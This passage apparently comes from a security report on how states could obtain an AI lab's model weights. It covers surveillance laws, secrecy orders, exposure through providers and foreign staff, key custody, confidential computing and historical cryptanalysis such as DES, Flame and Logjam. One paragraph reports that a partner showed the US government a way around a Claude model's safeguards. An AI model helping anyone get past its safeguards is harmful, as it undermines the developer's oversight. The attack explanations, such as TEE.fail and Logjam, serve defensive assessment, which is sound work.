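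Goitein replies that the promise doesn't bind the current administration or later ones. An administration can also abandon it without telling the public, so a lab should assume the power extends as far as the statute allows. The Brennan Center for Justice has asked the government to declassify the type of company involved, arguing that any foreign target who might react to the news has already read it in the press. A bill in the U.S. Congress would repeal the wider definition while extending Section 702 for four years.

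### An expired law that companies must still obey

The 2024 law was due to expire on 20 April 2026, but Congress extended it to 30 April and then to 12 June. The House voted 235 to 191 on 29 April to renew it until 2029, but the Senate voted 47 to 52 on 5 June against taking up the renewal, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the law lapsed at the end of 12 June, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) confirms the date.

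Collection continues because a transition rule keeps every existing order and directive in effect until it expires. Lawmakers and their aides say the court approved a new one-year certification in March. The public can't verify this because the court's order is classified and apparently had not been published by 22 June. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives 17 March 2027 as the last day of collection under the existing orders.

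The Congressional Research Service thinks the law weighs against a company that now refuses to comply with a directive. The transition rule preserves the court's power to enforce directives and punish disobedience as contempt, as well as the legal immunity of companies that comply. The same court also set a precedent when an earlier surveillance law expired in 2008, ruling that it could still enforce directives issued under that law. The appeals court upheld that decision without addressing jurisdiction, so some room for argument remains. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, warned before the lapse that continued collection was "not a certainty" and predicted litigation, as News From The States reported.

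So far, companies seem to be cooperating. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone. He still wanted a quick renewal so that internet companies would not start refusing to cooperate.

If Congress does nothing before March, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target whose communications it collects inside the United States. It will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, which would rule out many ordinary employees of foreign labs. FISA doesn't cover most collection outside the country, as Goitein notes, so the government could still tap cables abroad. In June, two senior senators asked the administration to prepare an executive order to fill the gap "if necessary".

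By 20 November, Congress had not settled the matter. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reported that Clayton, the Attorney General and the CIA director had jointly asked Congress to act before the new Democratic majority arrives in January, because that majority would probably demand stricter warrant rules. Eighty civil rights groups asked Democratic leaders for broader limits on surveillance. Some senior Democrats support an early renewal. Senator Ron Wyden, the law's best-known critic, said he had never felt so close to real reform.

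The government defends Section 702 by pointing to how much it uses the material, saying that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quotes the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, as warning that losing Section 702 would "significantly impair U.S. security". The briefing figure shows that agencies depend on the law, but it doesn't measure how much of the same intelligence they could obtain with individual court orders.

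Critics mostly object that officials can search the collected data for Americans without a warrant. Goitein counts more than 13,000 known searches of this kind in 2024. She also cites a March 2022 government notice that reported more than 278,000 FBI searches that broke the rules, and tens of thousands of improper searches linked to civil unrest. Official reviews suggest that the FBI has broken the rules less often since 2024, but the FBI did not track all its searches. This record suggests that even if an agency collects a lab's messages lawfully, officials may later search them for other purposes.

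### Changing a product

Ordering a provider to hand over data achieves little if only the customer holds the encryption keys, so some governments want the power to make providers change how their products work.

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to build or maintain the means to supply data demanded under a separate warrant or authorisation. A notice can require the company to remove "electronic protection applied by or on behalf of that operator". A judicial commissioner must approve the notice first, and the company can ask the minister to review it. Under 2024 amendments, the company can't reduce the state's existing access during the review.

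The wording is open to dispute for end-to-end encryption, in which only the users' devices hold the keys. On a broad reading, the company applies the protection because it wrote the software, but on a narrow reading the user applies it and the company has nothing to remove. A lab is better protected under this wording if it encrypts its files with its own tools before uploading them, because the cloud company then plays no part in the encryption.

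In the best-known case, the Washington Post reported in February 2025 that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud backups, including those of users outside Britain. The order concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys only on the user's trusted devices. Two weeks later, Apple withdrew the feature from new users in Britain and said that existing users there would have to turn it off.

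Apple also complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about British surveillance. The government wanted to keep the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025, which made public that Apple was challenging the government over its powers under the Act. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then the American intelligence director, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that Britain had issued a new notice in September, limited to British users' data. The government would neither confirm nor deny it.

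British ministers defend these powers as a way to investigate terrorism and child abuse, and stress that reading anyone's data requires further authorisation. Critics answer that criminals could find and use access built for one government, and that other governments will demand the same access. A 2024 breach supports the critics. Chinese state hackers known as Salt Typhoon entered several American telecom companies and, according to press reports and American officials, reached systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps.

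Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 has three instruments:

- A technical assistance request asks a company to help voluntarily. The heads of the intelligence agencies and the police can issue one, and it protects a company that helps from civil lawsuits.
- A technical assistance notice compels a company to give help that it can already give. The head of the domestic security service or of a police agency issues it.
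- A technical capability notice compels a company to build a new ability to help. Only the Attorney-General can issue it, with the communications minister's approval.

None of them can make a company build a "systemic weakness" into its encryption, or stop it from repairing one. The Act defines a systemic weakness as one that "affects a whole class of technology", and excludes one that the company introduces selectively into technology connected with a particular person. Under a separate clause, they also cannot make a company build a new ability to decrypt.

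The Australian government reads these clauses as a firm ban on backdoors. It says the powers serve only to carry out warrants and investigations that other laws already allow. Critics reply that "a whole class of technology" is vague, and that a company must often build a general tool to alter a single phone. A tool that sends a special update to one target could send it to anyone. Even a selective weakness could harm a lab, since an altered update sent only to its engineers' laptops might give access to the weights.

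Australian notices don't need a judge's approval in advance. In 2020, the official who reviews Australia's security laws recommended that independent decision-makers issue compulsory notices instead. Published police figures for the first two years showed only voluntary requests, and the domestic security service doesn't publish its totals. The police figures may mean the compulsory powers were unnecessary, or that companies agreed more readily because the powers existed.

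American law is less explicit about whether the government can make a provider change its product. A Section 702 directive can demand "assistance". Officials told Senator Ron Wyden in 2017 that they had not so far asked the FISA court to force a company to alter its encryption, but also said they didn't need the court's approval before asking a company for technical help.

### China's duty to help and its rule on flaws

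China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 creates a general duty to assist intelligence work, whereas the other countries' laws list particular powers. In a common English translation, Article 7 begins: "All organizations and citizens shall support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence efforts". They must do so in accordance with law and protect any intelligence secrets they learn. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask relevant organisations and citizens for "necessary support, assistance and cooperation". The Chinese verb translated here as "ask" can mean either "request" or "require", so translations differ on how forceful the article is.

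Many Western governments and security analysts read these articles as imposing an unlimited duty. The text doesn't exempt Chinese companies' foreign offices or customers, or require a court to approve demands. People who obstruct intelligence work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted in serious cases. On this reading, if an agency told a Chinese supplier to give the agency access to its equipment or hand over a foreign customer's data, the supplier would have to comply.

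The Chinese government and companies such as Huawei argue for a narrower reading. They say the words "in accordance with law" mean that an agency needs a specific legal basis for each demand. They also cite Article 8, which requires agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. Lawyers for Huawei argued in 2018 that nothing in the law authorises the state to make a manufacturer plant a backdoor.

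The text allows the narrower reading, but its limits only protect a company if someone can enforce them. The law lets people complain about abuses, but it doesn't provide for an independent court to hear a company's objection before the company has to comply. The ruling party also controls the courts. China's Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies, so a company may have to help however Article 7 is read. A lab that uses a Chinese supplier can't safely rely on the supplier to refuse a government demand.

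A 2021 regulation requires companies that make network products to report a software flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it. It also forbids people from giving details of unpublished flaws to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. The regulation encourages independent researchers to report flaws to the state but doesn't hold them to the two-day deadline, which is a weaker rule than RAND's summary suggests.

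The official case for the regulation is that early reports of flaws let the ministry warn hospitals and power companies and press the manufacturer for a fix. Critics think the same reports give China's hackers flaws to exploit. Researchers for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported in 2023 that the ministry shared its flaw database with bodies that include contractors for China's main intelligence agency. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to Chinese groups' growing use of zero-days.

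Both accounts can be true, since the same report helps both defenders and attackers until the manufacturer releases a fix. The evidence of offensive use is circumstantial, because the documents show who can see the reports, but outsiders can rarely prove that a particular attack began with one. The state does take early reporting seriously. In late 2021, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business after its staff found a severe flaw in the widely used program Log4j and told the program's developers without promptly telling the ministry.

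### Keeping silent

In all four countries, secrecy rules can stop a company from telling a lab about an order, but some rules are stricter than others. A Section 702 directive requires secrecy from the start, and a company that receives a British technical capability notice may not reveal even that the notice exists without a minister's permission. In Australia, unauthorised disclosure can be punished by up to five years in prison.

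Other secrecy orders need a separate decision. *In re Sealed Case* (Garcia, 2025), a federal appeals court opinion, explains that American investigators can subpoena user records from a provider and then ask a court to forbid the provider from disclosing the subpoena. The court must have reason to believe that disclosure would cause a specific harm, such as the destruction of evidence. The FBI can also demand basic customer records with a national security letter and impose secrecy itself, but a judge reviews the secrecy requirement if the recipient objects.

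Companies may publish some statistics on the orders they receive. American law lets them report intelligence orders in broad ranges, such as 0 to 499, after a delay. The bottom range includes zero, so a lab whose provider reports that range can't tell whether the provider has received any orders. Australian companies can publish totals for a six-month period.

The official record also has gaps. The American government publishes the number of Section 702 targets, but not the names of the companies that help. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an article by a critic of the law, describes an unreleased court ruling that reportedly faulted agencies for using filter tools to search Americans' messages without logging the searches. If so, official counts of searches were too low. China publishes no comparable figures on demands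 under its intelligence law.

A lab learns little by asking a provider whether it has received a secret order, because a provider that has received one may have to decline to answer, and a careful provider that hasn't may decline too. The provider can usually say what it would be able to hand over if an order came. Its contracts and system designs show whether it holds the decryption keys, whether its staff can access running machines, and whether it can send the lab's computers an update that the lab hasn't inspected.

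## Which governments can reach an AI lab through its providers?

A government can reach a lab through any provider or employee it has power over, so a lab with providers in several countries is exposed to several governments. An assessor can map this exposure from contracts, company records and system designs, without knowing whether any government has ever sent an order.

### A map for an invented lab

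Suppose an American lab trains its models on servers it rents from Host A, an American cloud company. Host B, the American subsidiary of a British cloud company, stores the lab's backups in Ohio. The lab serves customers in the Middle East from a rented data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It sends weights there over fibre leased from an American carrier and routed through Britain. An Australian company manages the keys to the lab's stored files, and some of Host A's support engineers work in China.

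| Provider | Who can give it orders | What they could obtain | Would the lab notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host A | United States | Stored data that Host A can decrypt; messages of the lab's foreign staff abroad | Not under a Section 702 directive; possibly under a warrant |
| Host B | United States; Britain, through the parent company | Backups, readable only with the key; possibly a change to the service | Probably not |
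| Data centre in the UAE | UAE | Physical access to machines running the model | Perhaps, if the lab has its own cameras and tamper alarms |
| Leased fibre | United States, Britain and other countries on the route | A copy of the traffic, readable wherever encryption is missing | No |
| Key-management company | Australia | The keys to stored files | Only if reliable logs show the lab every use of a key |
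| Host A's engineers in China | China | Details of Host A's systems; possibly harmful commands on its servers | Only if Host A shares its maintenance records |

For each provider, the assessor has to ask where the company and its parent are incorporated, where the equipment is, and where the people who can operate it live. Any of these can give a government power over the provider. The same questions apply to subcontractors, which the lab may never have heard of.

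Exposures can also combine. Britain could obtain the encrypted backups from Host B, and Australia could obtain the key. Neither would have the model alone, but the two countries are close intelligence partners and could share what they obtained. An assessor who rated the two providers separately might call both low risk. Britain and Australia are American allies and might never do this, but the map records what governments could do, since their intentions can change faster than a lab can move its data.

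### Data centres abroad

Stargate UAE, near Abu Dhabi, is a real counterpart to the invented lab's foreign data centre. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi*, the Abu Dhabi company G42 is paying for it, and OpenAI and Oracle will run it. The UAE's national security adviser, who is also the president's brother, controls G42, so the state may be able to get G42's cooperation as landlord without a formal order.

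The plan is for one gigawatt of computing capacity, with the first 200 megawatts due by the end of 2026. In October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) said it was unclear how far this first phase had progressed. The same month, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described this phase as almost finished and quoted an executive at a state-owned AI company who said work had never stopped.

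War has already changed the larger project around it. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target in April. Reuters reported in September that the UAE was reworking its planned five-gigawatt campus into a network of smaller sites, some of them underground. Spreading out the sites protects against missiles but could make theft easier, because each extra site that runs a model needs its own copy of the weights and a link to transfer it.

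The safeguards that governments have announced mostly concern chips. The US Commerce Department said in 2025 that American companies would operate the data centres, and it later approved chip sales to G42 on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. American operators can normally keep local staff away from the machines, but they would have much more trouble keeping out a government that controls the building, the power supply and the police.

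The site will probably hold model weights, because the UAE wants to offer fast data services to Africa and India, and models respond fastest when they run near their users. OpenAI could limit the possible loss by keeping its most capable models elsewhere. An assessor should ask any lab with a foreign site which models it sends there and who decides. The question will also come up with Saudi Arabia, whose state-owned company Humain plans 1.9 gigawatts of data centres by 2030 with American partners.

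### Engineers in a third country

A government can reach an AI lab through a provider's staff, even if the provider's headquarters and data centres are in other countries. The investigative newsroom ProPublica revealed in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be American citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft met this rule by hiring "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who typed in the foreign engineers' commands.

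An engineer in China took on a support request, met an escort on a video call and described the job. The engineer then sent the commands, and the escort pasted them into the government's system. Many escorts couldn't judge what they were pasting. One advertised escort job paid from $18 an hour and required a security clearance, but technical skills were only a preference. At one contractor, about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these exchanges a month. A former Microsoft engineer who worked on the arrangement said that an escort would have "no idea" if a script named as a server repair was malicious, though he thought such a script could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

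Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that staff requests went through an internal review. A former Microsoft vice president pointed to audit logs and called the remaining risk minimal. ProPublica found no attack that came through the escorts. But a Yale specialist in Chinese law told its reporters that a Chinese citizen could hardly resist a direct request from the security forces, and a former senior official at the CIA and NSA said he would have loved to have such access.

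Within days of the report, Microsoft announced that it had stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department systems. The department later banned the practice and required companies to keep records of maintenance by foreign engineers. It did not ban escorted engineers from other countries, and ProPublica noted that Microsoft's staff in India and the European Union also worked on these systems. Microsoft had used similar arrangements at parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments.

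The case also shows how security paperwork can obscure a risk. Microsoft said it had disclosed the escorts to the government, and its 125-page security plan of February 2025 did mention them. But ProPublica obtained the plan and found that it referred only to "non-screened personnel", not to China or foreign engineers. Microsoft had hired and paid the outside assessor, Kratos, as the government's scheme allows. Kratos denied that payment influenced its findings. A former chief information officer of the department blamed a failure to ask the vendor "the perfect question". For a lab, that question is what country each person who can send commands to its servers works from, including contractors and people who send commands through a colleague.

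### When one government's access serves another

US law requires carriers to build systems for court-ordered wiretaps into their networks, and foreign hackers can target these systems. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to TechTarget, that the Chinese group Salt Typhoon had hacked AT&T, Verizon and Lumen, among others, and may have reached their wiretap systems.

The FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, confirmed part of this in November 2024. They said that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied "certain information" subject to court-ordered requests. They did not say that the hackers could run their own wiretaps. A Congressional Research Service report, summarised by Alston Privacy, says only that the hackers "may have" infiltrated the built-in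 access system. Even a list of wiretap requests would be valuable, because China could use it to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

The breach shows that access one government requires can end up serving another, though it doesn't show that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems. A senior FBI official said in Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) that these systems were just one of several targets. In the invented lab's case, China has no authority over the American carrier, but it might still reach the leased line by hacking the carrier. The map should therefore list both the governments that can give orders and any state that could plausibly break into the systems that carry those orders out.

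The danger remains. In a joint advisory, CISA (2025) and its foreign partners described Chinese hackers maintaining long-term access to networks worldwide. Three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment and data-centre space in the United States years after regulators had tried to remove them, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*. One carrier's network appeared on routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used. The House committee behind the findings did not allege that the carrier's employees took part, according to SC Media's *Chinese telecom companies retain US network ties despite security concerns*.

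American regulators have withdrawn the telecom safeguards they adopted after the Salt Typhoon hacks. *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would replace them with voluntary practices and independent certification. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reported that the government had been warned four years earlier that weaknesses in the networks had created a "perilous" situation. The withdrawal and the warning give labs further reason to encrypt their traffic before it reaches the carrier.

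### The lab's own government

A lab's home government can give orders to both the lab and its providers. RAND's warning about states that use their powers at home concerned cyber and physical operations, but a 2026 dispute showed how an American lab might face more open pressure.

In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all of his department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", according to the legal site Lawfare. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted to keep its contract's limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In late February, the department threatened to cancel the $200 million contract and label the company a supply-chain risk. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

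Fortune (2026) described this last threat as an attempt to make Anthropic hand over an unrestricted version of Claude. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive confirmed that the department had threatened to use the Act to force the removal of the safeguards. He refused to remove them, and pointed out that the department was calling Claude both a security risk and essential to national security.

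An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said that such a use would be unprecedented. Within days, the administration apparently dropped the idea and chose the supply-chain label instead, so no court ruled on whether the Act can force a lab to surrender or retrain a model. The extension then in force ran only through September 2026, so an assessor who cites this power should check that it still exists.

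The lawsuits that followed are about the label. On 27 August, a federal judge in California ruled that it was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government (MeriTalk, *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another law by two votes to one (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

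A provider can also help its government without being ordered to. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says that a "trusted partner" showed the US government a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. On 12 June, after that disclosure, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Nothing in this account suggests that Amazon looked inside the servers it hosts, but a lab's host may have its own reasons to cooperate with the state.

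People disagree about whether a security assessment should count a lab's home government as a threat. One view is that lawful access is a form of oversight, because legislatures grant these powers and courts can review many of their uses. On this view, it is misleading to list warrants and burglaries in the same table of threats. The Pentagon argues that private companies should not be able to constrain military action (The Daily Record, *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting*, 2026). Even Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has argued that the government should have the power to block models that pose unacceptable risks, provided there are protections against political favouritism.

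The opposing view is that a security claim describes who can get the weights, whether or not they are entitled to them. A foreign customer or government that relies on the claim may care a great deal about American access. After Salt Typhoon, even people who trust their own government have a reason to care, because someone else may steal its access.

For an assessment, the case for disclosure is stronger. A claim of protection against "all states" is false even if the US government's access is legal and justified. A lab can correct the claim by adding that it excludes orders from the US government. Adding this exception doesn't limit the government's powers or reveal whether it has used them.

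### Who holds the keys

Who holds the encryption keys determines what a government can get by issuing an order to a cloud provider. The provider typically encrypts each file with a separate key, then encrypts that key with a master key. A government can force a provider that holds the master key to decrypt the file. If only the lab holds the master key, the provider can hand over only the encrypted file. The government must then go to the lab for the contents, so the lab will at least know about the demand.

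Many hosts offer "customer-managed keys", a name that can mislead because the host often keeps the key in its own hardware while the customer controls when it may be used. The host may have designed that hardware so that its staff can't extract the key, but the lab still relies on that design. An assessor should find out where the master key physically is and who could change the rules for using it.

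Lavabit, a small email company in Texas, shows what happens when a provider does hold a key. In June 2013, American investigators wanted data about one customer, widely understood to be Edward Snowden. Lavabit encrypted stored mail so that even the company needed the customer's password to read it. But the company held the private key that protected every customer's connection to its servers, and anyone with that key could capture passwords as people logged in.

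The owner, Ladar Levison, resisted, and a court ordered him to hand over the key, even though the key could expose the traffic of about 400,000 customers. He first supplied it as an 11-page printout in tiny type. The court then fined him $5,000 a day until he provided a usable copy, which he did after two days. He closed the company on 8 August, under orders not to explain why. An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014, mainly because he had not raised his legal objections properly in the lower court, so it did not decide how far the government may go in demanding such keys. Lavabit's customers had chosen a provider that was willing to fight for them, but the court could still force it to hand over the key because it had one.

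A lab that keeps its own keys must still release them to the host's machines to run a model there, and an administrator might then copy the weights from memory. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap:

1. The chip sets aside a protected area and encrypts the memory that belongs to it, using a key that stays inside the chip.
2. The chip signs a statement of which software is running there. This is called attestation.
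3. The lab's key server checks the statement and releases the key to the weights only if the software is the version the lab approved.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside the protected area, where the host's own software and staff can't read them.

If this works, an order to the host's administrators yields only ciphertext, even while the model is running. The lab must still trust the chip's manufacturer, which designs the protection and vouches for the signatures. The main manufacturers of these chips are American, so the US government may gain access through the chip company instead of the host.

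The host also still has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors and could use them to forge attestations. Both companies exclude physical attacks of this kind from what their products are meant to protect against. Confidential computing therefore protects much better against a remote engineer than against a government that can enter the building.

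The invented lab could use these tools to considerably reduce governments' access through its providers. If it moved its keys from the Australian company to its own equipment and replaced the old ones, Australia would lose its route to the keys, and Britain could get only ciphertext from Host B. Confidential computing would make it much harder for Host A's engineers in China to read the weights. The UAE could still try to attack the hardware in its territory, and the US government could still give orders to the lab.

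## Can a state break encryption that others trust?

A state that can't steal the keys to a lab's data or order someone to hand them over would have to break the encryption itself. Intelligence agencies have known methods of attack years before the public did, but no one is publicly known to have broken a modern cipher that its users had set up properly. The best-documented successes involve old algorithms and short keys. Quantum computers are a more predictable threat. A large one could decrypt traffic that states record today.

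### The method that IBM and the NSA kept secret

In the early 1970s, a bank asked IBM to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. The cipher IBM designed became an American national standard in 1977, called the Data Encryption Standard (DES). IBM published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design, and many people suspected a hidden trapdoor.

Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explained why the DES design team had kept its design rules secret. He had been on the team, which by 1974 knew a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. After discussions with the NSA, the team withheld the rules because publishing them would have revealed the method and weakened the American lead in cryptography.

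DES encrypts a message in 16 rounds. In each round it combines part of the message with part of the key, flipping a message bit wherever the key has a 1, and then looks up the result in eight fixed tables. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt two messages, *a* and *b*, that differ in chosen places. The same key *k* flips the same bits in both, so it cancels out of the difference between them (⊕ marks the bits where two values differ):

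(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The attacker therefore knows the difference between the inputs to a table, even without the key. The tables turn some input differences into particular output differences more often than would happen by chance. In Coppersmith's example, 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs with a certain difference give the same output difference, when an even spread would give 2. The attacker can work out the key by following the most likely differences through the rounds over a huge number of message pairs.

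IBM's team set a maximum of 8 out of 32 for every table. It also arranged the tables so that any difference would spread to many of them, and each table it reaches makes the attacker's prediction at least four times less likely to hold. The best attack that Eli Biham and Adi Shamir later found requires the target machine to encrypt more than a petabyte of text chosen by the attacker, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

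Parts of the method first appeared in open research in 1988, and Sean Murphy published it in 1990, so the secret lasted about fifteen years. Coppersmith admitted to strong opinions about DES, but anyone can check the published tables against his rules, and other researchers had already worked out several of the rules from the tables alone. Coppersmith also wrote that the method works against many other ciphers, so the NSA could presumably have used it on foreign ones during those years. IBM's engineers knew it too, so a company can sometimes share an agency's lead.

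DES was eventually broken because its 56-bit key was too short, as critics had complained since the 1970s. *Data Encryption Standard*, a history by the American standards institute NIST, reports that a network of computers found a key in about five months in 1997 by trying possible keys. A year later, a campaign group built a machine for about $130,000 that found a key in four and a half days on average.

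### Flame's forged Microsoft certificate

Flame is espionage software that Iran's computer emergency team and two security labs discovered in May 2012, mostly on machines in Iran. It recorded keystrokes, Skype calls and sound from microphones. It spread by posing as Microsoft's Windows Update service on local networks and sending other computers a malicious update with a valid Microsoft signature.

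The attackers had forged the certificate behind that signature. To sign a file, an authority signs a short fingerprint of it called a hash. If an attacker can make two files with the same hash (a collision) and persuade the authority to sign the harmless one, the signature is also valid for the other. Researchers produced collisions in MD5, a widely used hash function, in 2004. Others later showed how to make two different, meaningful certificates collide, and released their tools in 2009. Microsoft was moving away from MD5 but had overlooked a licensing service that still signed with it.

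Marc Stevens, who had helped develop the public attack, analysed the forgery. Nobody has found the malicious certificate's harmless twin, but he reconstructed the part of the twin that made the two collide. The attack didn't match any published method. In a statement from CWI, the Dutch research institute where he worked, he called it a "completely new variant" whose design had required "world-class cryptanalysis".

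Fillinger and Stevens reconstructed the attack more fully in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, and estimated that one collision took about 40,000 hours of work by a single processor core. About 560 cores could do this in three days, which is within reach of a university group. The attack needed about 27 times as much computation as the best published method. Fillinger and Stevens saw clear expertise in it but "no indications at all of superior techniques".

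Fillinger and Stevens doubted that Flame's makers were hiding better methods. It was not yet publicly known that an analyst could reconstruct an attack from a single certificate, so the makers had little reason to hold back. If they had wanted to conceal their skill, they could have used the free public tools.

Malware experts were nearly certain that a state had built Flame, and unnamed officials told the Washington Post that it was a joint American and Israeli project. The case is good evidence that a state used an unpublished attack on real targets, but weak evidence that the state was ahead of open research, since researchers had broken the targeted algorithm eight years earlier. A similar attack could work against an AI lab if one forgotten machine still accepted obsolete signatures. The attacker would then be inside the lab's network and could look for the weights.

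### Logjam and the shared primes

The ordinary form of Diffie–Hellman key exchange uses a large prime number that both sides know. Good primes take effort to generate, so software makers reused a few standard ones in millions of machines. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019), which updates the 2015 paper on the Logjam attack, argued that a state had the resources to break the most popular of these primes. After one very large calculation for each prime, the state could decrypt any connection that used it with little further computation.

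In the example with 23 and 5 from the beginning of this report, an eavesdropper can prepare a table in advance, noting that 5 to the power 2 leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 23, and that 5 to the power 16 leaves 3. When one side sends 8, which is 2 × 2 × 2, the eavesdropper adds the matching powers, 2 + 2 + 2, to get the secret power, 6. When the other side sends 19, which isn't a product of numbers in the table, the eavesdropper multiplies it by 5 to get 95, which leaves a remainder of 3. The table lists the power 16 for 3, and multiplying by 5 added one to the power, so the secret power is 15. The same table works against everyone who uses 23 and 5.

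The number field sieve is the best known way to build the table for primes used in practice. Computers search for numbers that split into small primes, solve the enormous set of equations these produce, and store the results. This work depends only on the shared prime. The eavesdropper needs the numbers from a particular connection only for the last, much shorter step.

Adrian and colleagues, academics using idle computers, tried this on 512-bit primes, which some servers still accepted because of American export limits from the 1990s. The preparation took a week for each prime, and breaking each connection then took a median of 70 seconds. In the Logjam attack, someone in the middle of a connection tricks both sides into using one of these short primes. Among the million most popular websites, the attack worked against 8.4 percent of those that offered encrypted connections.

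"Imperfect Forward Secrecy" could only estimate the computation needed for 1024-bit primes. It put the preparation at about 6 million years on one processor core and each later connection at about 30 days, so the preparation takes roughly 70 million times as much computation. Custom chips would make it affordable. The 2015 version estimated that a machine able to process one prime a year would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but the 2019 version lowered this to about $13 million, with $8 million for the search and $5 million for the equations. The paper warned that such estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten. Its forecast for 768-bit primes was about seven times too high, as another team's calculation showed in 2016.

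Their scans in early 2015 showed how many servers a passive eavesdropper could have read.

| Type of server | After breaking the most useful 1024-bit prime | After breaking ten |
|---|---|---|
| Popular websites | 17.9% | 24.0% |
| VPNs (encrypted links between offices or to staff at home), older protocol | 66.1% | 66.1% |
| VPNs, newer protocol | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| SSH servers (used for remote logins) | 25.7% | 25.7% |

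The VPN and SSH figures are for one prime, and websites more often used another, so an agency that prepared tables for both could have read much of the world's office traffic. The intelligence budget that includes the NSA was $10.5 billion in 2012, more than 800 times the estimated cost of the machine.

Adrian and colleagues concluded that leaked documents were consistent with the NSA having broken VPN encryption mathematically, but didn't prove it. The documents describe a system that collected the opening messages of VPN connections, sent them to powerful computers and got back the keys. The system needed both sides of the key exchange and any password the two sides shared, as a mathematical attack would. It seemed to work on a broad range of VPNs without the NSA having to hack each one. But the documents also mention malware on routers that made decryption possible without the opening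 messages.

The exposure has probably fallen a lot since 2015. Browsers now reject short primes, and Chrome dropped this form of Diffie–Hellman. TLS 1.3, the version of web encryption published in 2018, allows only primes of 2048 bits or more. Most connections now use elliptic curves, for which nobody has published a comparable shortcut. 1024-bit primes are most likely to survive in old VPN equipment, where an assessor can find them by checking the settings.

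Logjam isn't strictly a state-only attack, because a rich enough private group could buy the chips needed for it. A state's advantage is its supply of recorded traffic to decrypt. Halderman (2015), one of Logjam's discoverers, pointed out that weaknesses on this scale also endanger Americans. He added that security engineers hesitated to follow the NSA's advice because it had apparently tried to plant backdoors in standards.

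### What the absence of a known break shows

The leaked documents also show that agencies put great effort into getting around encryption without breaking its mathematics. The New York Times reported in 2013 that the NSA kept a database of keys for commercial products, and that independent cryptographers thought it had probably obtained many by hacking companies. The Intercept reported in 2015 that British and American agencies had hacked Gemalto, a SIM card maker, to steal the keys that protect phone calls. Gemalto said an attack had probably taken place but had not led to a massive theft of keys. Der Spiegel published documents from 2012 in which the NSA described some well-made encryption tools as a major problem for its analysts.

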